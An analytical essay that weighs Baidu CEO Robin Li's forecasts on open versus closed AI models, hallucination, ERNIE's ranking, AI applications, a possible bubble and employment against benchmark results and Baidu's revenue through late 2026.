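Later estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, and they measure the gap in different ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it in days. For each open model, he finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and the Chinese model Kimi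 K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. By 3 December Kimi, still the best open model, was 93 days behind. The lag rises and falls without much of a trend, so on this measure the gap has not widened since Li's talk.

Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. The score gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another Epoch AI estimate on the same index gives a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

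Li's argument about benchmarks has held up much better than his forecast. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This is what one would expect if the models' developers had trained them for the public benchmarks, deliberately or not. The gap was smallest around the release of R1.

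Similarly, the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or unpublished answers. Secrecy may not explain the whole change, because the firm also added harder tasks. On a set of scientific research tasks, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

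Whether Li was right therefore depends on which models and which measure he had in mind. The best closed models have similar scores. When Artificial Analysis launched the new index on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by two OpenAI models with 57 and 55. The gap between closed and open models depends on the test. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, called it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead, considering how much more computing power their makers have. But he also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

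Li told his staff that a company always six months ahead of its competitors has won and might have 70% of the market. By Raschka's count, no closed model has that kind of lead over Kimi.

### Open and closed models

In the same talk, an employee asked whether open models, which were catching up, would destroy the business of companies that sell closed ones. Li's answer was mainly about cost. Running a large model takes expensive chips, and a closed model's owner can spread that expense over all its customers. Li said Baidu kept the chips that ran ERNIE busy more than 90% of the time. A firm that downloads an open model must provide its own chips, which sit idle when nobody is using the model. He rejected the comparison with Linux, the free operating system, because people who installed Linux had already paid for the computer. Li concluded that open models are valuable for teaching and research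 but have "no advantage" in business, where companies want the best results at the lowest cost.

ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that he also put it more rudely, repeatedly calling open-source AI a "wealth trap". This is probably a loose translation of 智商税 ("IQ tax"), Chinese slang for money that gullible people waste.

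The argument about idle chips is sound for a small firm that runs a model in its own office. It does not apply to a cloud company that downloads an open model and rents it out to thousands of customers, because that company can keep its chips as busy as Baidu's and has no research costs to recover. Cloud companies were already doing this in 2024. Several can offer the same open model and compete on price, whereas a closed model's owner alone sets its price. Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model is good enough for a task, although many people still pay for the most capable closed model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automated work. Li was right that closed models would continue to produce the best results, but wrong that open ones had nothing to offer a business.

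Baidu changed course within a year. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 appeared, Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening up the best models helps them spread. The company released ERNIE 4.5 as an open model that June. Li's explanation didn't address cost, so he may still believe that closed models are cheaper to run, but Baidu probably expected some business advantage from giving a model away.

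On 5 November 2026 Baidu published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which has 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 14 billion at a time, so it costs less to run. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) says the company hopes to spare other developers the cost of training such a model from scratch. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that on 24 November Baidu released a version with further training for coding and office work, under a licence that allows commercial use. Customers can now run that model on their own machines, which Li had called inefficient, instead of paying for Baidu's cloud service.

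### Hallucination

In October 2024 Li said that hallucination, the stating of falsehoods as fact by AI models, was largely solved. Baidu repeated the idea in the following months. Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes the company's view that AI had gone from confidently producing nonsense to being usable and trustworthy. To reduce hallucination in images, Baidu had also built iRAG, which looks up reference material before generating a picture. The company concluded from this that AI applications were about to take off, so Li's claim about accuracy also supported his sales pitch for them.

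Artificial Analysis tests hallucination with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20 of its 100 responses were false.

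In October 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5 nevertheless had the best overall score on this benchmark when the new index came out. It scored 48, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That score and the 50% rate together imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% wrongly.

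These questions are harder than most that people ask a chatbot, partly because Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy. A chatbot that searches the web before answering would also make fewer mistakes. Li could say that he meant everyday use, but trusting a chatbot includes trusting it to admit when it does not know. Two years after his claim, two of the strongest models in the world still guessed at least half the time when they did not know an answer, and the problem is unlikely to have been solved in 2024 and then come back. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% suggests that developers can now train a model to stop guessing if they make it a priority.

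### ERNIE in late 2026

Baidu had a long head start in China. It launched its chatbot in March 2023 and claimed more than 100 million users by the end of that year, but by February 2025 it was one of many Chinese companies competing in the same market, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 Baidu's management told investors that ERNIE would return to the industry's top tier, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026). By saying "return", management also admitted that ERNIE was no longer in the top tier.

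It is harder to say how far ERNIE has fallen. When Artificial Analysis announced its new index in October, it highlighted three Chinese models: Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 each. The announcement gives no score for ERNIE. Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash afterwards, but the base version can't be fairly compared with finished chatbots because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The version of 24 November has had this training, so outsiders can now test it against Kimi and DeepSeek on equal terms.

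Li no longer compares ERNIE with the best American model as he did in 2023. At Baidu's conference on 12 November 2026, he said that large models were developing along two paths, one towards greater intelligence and one towards practical value, and that Baidu was following both. *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* (赵, 2026) describes the two models Baidu launched that day. One is a fast reasoning model first developed for Baidu's search engine, and the other animates faces in videos at what Baidu says is half the usual cost. Both belong to the practical path. Li also promised to keep investing in more advanced models, but neither he nor Baidu's management has said when ERNIE should return to the top tier, or which ranking they would use to judge that.

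## Applications and jobs: the forecasts made since 2023

At the 2023 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, Robin Li forecast that within ten years half of all jobs would be prompt engineering or at least involve it. Prompt engineering means writing instructions that get a language model to produce the desired result. Li has since made forecasts about AI applications, a possible bubble and employment, but most have no deadline.

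| Date | Forecast or claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Large models will create jobs, not reduce them | None | Too vague to judge |
| 2023 | Half of all jobs will be, or will involve, prompt engineering | 2033 | Still open |
| October 2024 | About 1% of AI companies will survive the bursting of a bubble | None | Too vague to judge |
| October 2024 | AI will take 10 to 30 years to displace jobs | October 2034 to October 2054 | Still open |
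| Early 2025 | 2025 "may" be the year AI agents take off | End of 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| November 2025 | The industry is moving towards a structure in which applications earn the most | None (claim) | Too vague to judge |
| November 2026 | AI could prove a bubble if it does not raise companies' revenue or profit | None | Too vague to judge |

### Half of all jobs

English reports of the speech differ on whether half of all jobs will "be" prompt engineering or "will involve" it. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Large Models Are Redefining AI and Shaping the Next Industrial Revolution* uses "will involve". Baidu's own technology managers run the Salon, an event series, which is a reason to prefer that wording, but the text is a condensed summary, not a transcript.

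On the stricter reading, half of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, or about 1.75 billion people, would be prompt engineers by 2033. That is roughly twice the number who now work in farming. This version of the forecast will almost certainly fail, because more than 1.5 billion people would have to change occupation in under seven years.

The looser version requires only that half of all workers sometimes give instructions to an AI system. This is far more plausible, but it is not certain, because many people farm, build, drive or look after others for a living. The result will also depend on how often a worker must prompt an AI system to be counted, since an accountant who asks a chatbot one question a month does a job that involves prompting only in a very weak sense.

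Li seems to have meant more than that, since he also expected skill with prompts to affect people's earnings more than coding skill, according to the Salon's summary. But in July 2024 he named prompt engineers and data labellers among new jobs with low barriers to entry, the financial news service Futu reported. Employers seldom pay a premium for a skill that almost anyone can learn. He still listed the prompt engineer as a new kind of job in a signed article of early 2025, which the trade news site ijiwei reprinted.

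Careful wording of prompts matters less with newer AI systems. Users of early chatbots learned tricks that later models no longer need, such as telling the model to reason step by step. An agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, can also look up missing details or ask for them. In May 2026, Li told Baidu's developer conference that competition in the industry had moved from models to agents, according to TechNode (2026).

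Users still have to tell agents what they want. ifeng's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Li advised companies to teach AI their valuable but unwritten rules for getting things done. An employee who writes down such rules for an agent is instructing an AI system, even if nobody calls it prompt engineering. The spread of agents therefore supports Li's forecast if he meant prompt engineering as a part of ordinary work, but weakens it if he meant an occupation.

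Li has since given a reason to doubt forecasts this far ahead. When Campbell asked him in November 2025 how AI would change society in ten years, Li said it was "very hard to imagine", because a year earlier he could not have imagined how powerful the technology would become.

### Too many models, too few applications

In November 2023, a month after presenting ERNIE 4.0, Li called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). He wanted fewer companies to build their own models and more to build AI-native applications, his term for products designed around a language model from the start. The advice suited Baidu, which already had a model to sell to companies building applications.

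Retellings of his speeches from that autumn also include a forecast of millions of AI-native applications, but the wording is unconfirmed and the forecast has no deadline. Counting applications would prove little, since language models can now write small programs on request and millions could exist with hardly any users. The examples in his Zhongguancun speech, all from American companies, set a higher standard: DoNotPay for legal help, Jasper for marketing text and Speak for language lessons.

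Li's statements on timing are easier to compare with one another than with any outside measure. Around the start of 2025, Baidu expected applications to shine like a sky full of stars, according to Xinmin Weekly. Li wrote in his signed article that 2025 might be the year in which agents took off. That November he told Campbell that he had seen AI create value in all kinds of applications over the previous half-year. But in May 2026 he said the turn to agents was happening that year, and in November 2026 he said uptake of applications was "below expectations", according to Eastmoney's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期 不解决可能变成泡沫 这是今年最紧迫的问题* (2026). By his own account, then, he had been at least a year too early, and his 2025 forecast avoids being wrong only because he wrote "might".

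### Where the money goes

Li responded to talk of an AI bubble at the Baidu World conference on 13 November 2025. According to GMT8 Press' *Robin Li talks about the controversy of the AI bubble* (2025), he described the industry's earnings as a pyramid, with chips taking the vast majority, models less and applications least. He told Campbell that models earned about a tenth as much as chips. In NetEase's *Baidu Pushes Into AI Chip Development*, he calls this structure "extremely unhealthy and unsustainable" and speaks of ten or even a hundred times more value in models or applications. He also said the pyramid was already turning upside down.

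The reasoning behind this is mostly sound. Companies buy chips to run models and use models to run applications, so money from outside the industry comes mainly from the people and firms that use the applications. If those users pay less than the underlying models and infrastructure cost, investors have to cover the difference, and they won't do that forever. But the makers of applications may not keep most of the money. As long as chips are scarce, an application company can charge its customers a lot and still pay most of it to its chip and cloud suppliers.

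Baidu sells at several of these levels, so its accounts are a partial test. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from Baidu, Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* and Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). The cloud figure for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 94% growth that Baidu reported a year later.

| | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
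|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.9 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| AI applications | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Cloud revenue for each yuan from applications | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The ratio of Baidu's cloud revenue to its application revenue rose from about 2 to 1 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 3 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, twice what it had been a year earlier. In the year after Li said that the industry's pyramid was turning over, Baidu's revenue shifted toward cloud, at the bottom of the pyramid, relative to applications.

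The claim doesn't hold under a broader definition of applications either. AI-native marketing, the advertising built on agents and digital humans, could reasonably be counted as an application. With it included, applications would have brought in slightly more revenue than cloud in the second quarter of 2025 (5.1 billion yuan to 4.9 billion), but far less by the third quarter of 2026 (5.0 billion to 8.2 billion). Robotaxis, which Li considers a model application, have no revenue line of their own.

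Much of the growth came from renting out GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Revenue from these rentals rose 191% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Li said the business now contributed a larger share of Baidu's profit, according to ifeng. In his 2023 speech he had divided the industry into chips, frameworks (the software used to build models), models and applications. By November 2026 he had replaced frameworks in this list with cloud infrastructure, which now brings in about 62% of Baidu's AI revenue.

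Baidu also counts as AI applications some products that are not AI-native in Li's sense. Two of the main ones, the document library Wenku and the storage service Baidu Drive, are older than ERNIE and had AI added later. Their users seem to want the AI features. 杨 reports that the share of daily users who used these features was 60.7% higher in September 2026 than a year before. Application revenue stayed flat, so Baidu has apparently given most of this value away. Baidu also says that its industrial agent Famou has customers in 25 of China's 41 branches of industry, but that could mean only one customer in each.

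These accounts cover one company over six quarters, and Baidu takes the segment figures from unaudited internal records. They may also leave out other firms' success with applications. When a company rents Baidu's computing to run its own product, Baidu's accounts include only the rent, not the product's sales. Baidu's revenue from outside customers who pay by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) was more than 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and many of those customers are presumably building applications. But Baidu did not give the amount, so the growth may have started from very little.

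Baidu's cloud revenue includes payments for the use of models as well as chips, so it doesn't match any single level of Li's pyramid. High prices may also have inflated cloud revenue. Li said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) business summit in November 2026 that computing was scarce globally and that its price was rising fast. If supply catches up, cloud revenue could shrink relative to application revenue even if applications don't improve.

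### One per cent, and a bubble

Li made his best-known bubble forecast in October 2024, at a *Harvard Business Review* conference. According to Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*, he said that the AI bubble would burst after a period of euphoria, as in earlier waves of technology, and that "probably one percent of the companies" would survive. Au, writing for the business news site Bamboo Works, reported that this 1% would create huge value.

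The headline of Ukrainska Pravda's *Baidu CEO says 99% of AI startups will disappear in the future* (2024) is bolder than Li's prediction that 1% of AI companies would create huge value, because a company can survive without doing so. A firm that provides a living for ten employees, for example, has neither created huge value nor disappeared. If Li meant only that about 1% of AI companies would become very large, the forecast is not very daring, since few startups in any industry do. Checking the bolder version would require a list of AI companies from October 2024, a date for the count, and a rule for startups that larger firms buy, none of which Li supplied.

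Over the next two years he became less certain that the bubble would burst. He told Campbell in November 2025 that AI would be "just a bubble" if applications did not succeed. At the APEC summit a year later, he said that spending on AI had not yet brought most companies significant gains in revenue or profit. He warned that fears of an AI bubble "could well become a reality" unless that changed, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026).

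The reports differ on which companies have to profit. ifeng refers to those that have invested heavily in AI, which would include Baidu and its rivals. In Caixin's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026), there is a bubble if most companies that use AI see no growth in profit. Caixin's version is the easiest to test. Li had just said that most companies were not seeing such gains ("For most, the answer is no"), according to EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026). Together with Caixin's condition, this means that the bubble already exists, whereas in AsiaOne's version it is still avoidable.

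Profit growth among users is also an imperfect test for a bubble. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so customers gain and profits stay the same. The firms would still have to pay for AI to stay in business, and its suppliers could do well. Users could also profit from cheap AI while the investors who paid for the data centres lost their money. A better test would compare what AI suppliers earn from customers with what they spend, including the cost of chips that wear out or become obsolete.

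Li blamed the slow gains mainly on how companies organise themselves. According to Eastmoney, he compared AI with the electric motor, which added little to economic output until factories had assembly lines. He advised firms to loosen the boundaries between jobs, record what experienced employees know and connect the steps of their work so data can flow through them. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports similar advice, that employees should take on several roles and work alongside agents.

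The comparison with electricity is a good reason to expect larger gains later, but it doesn't help someone who has to repay a loan for chips next year. It is also convenient for a supplier, because it implies that the problem is how customers are organised and not the product. Li was promoting Baidu's newly opened "Token Exchange", which connects buyers of AI computing with suppliers, as a way to ease the shortage. Still, Baidu earns a growing part of its profit from renting out chips, so Li had little to gain from telling an audience of chief executives that most buyers were not yet profiting. That claim is therefore more credible than his explanation for it.

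### Jobs lost and jobs created

In Tianjin in May 2023, Li said that large models would not reduce employment but would create more new jobs, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023). In July 2024, he described AI as a "co-pilot" that would not replace people and would need their supervision. In October 2024, at the conference where he made the 1% forecast, he said that AI would take another 10 to 30 years to displace human jobs. Tech.co links this estimate to how long he thought AI would need to become smarter than humans. He had already said in Paris in May 2024 that many people overstated how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive, according to Yicai Global.

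The window runs from October 2034 to October 2054, which is wide enough to make the forecast fairly safe against delay. It could still fail if AI displaces many workers before 2034. Tying job losses to superhuman intelligence is a weak point, because employers can cut jobs long before a machine is smarter than a person. If software lets six people do the work of ten, and demand for the work does not grow, employers need four fewer people.

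Li made much the same point in November 2025. He told Campbell that AI's effect on productivity would put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term, but that new technology would create many more jobs in the longer term. This reverses the order of his 2024 forecast, which put the losses at least a decade away. If "displace" includes ordinary job losses from higher productivity, Li had given up that forecast after 13 months. The two statements are compatible only if the word means something drastic, such as machines taking over most of the work in whole occupations.

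Li's example of new work was data labelling, in which people mark up text or images so that models can learn from them. He said Baidu had helped many cities set up labelling centres that employ thousands of people. China has more than 700 million workers, so if AI displaced even 1% of them, offsetting the loss would take more than 7 million new jobs.
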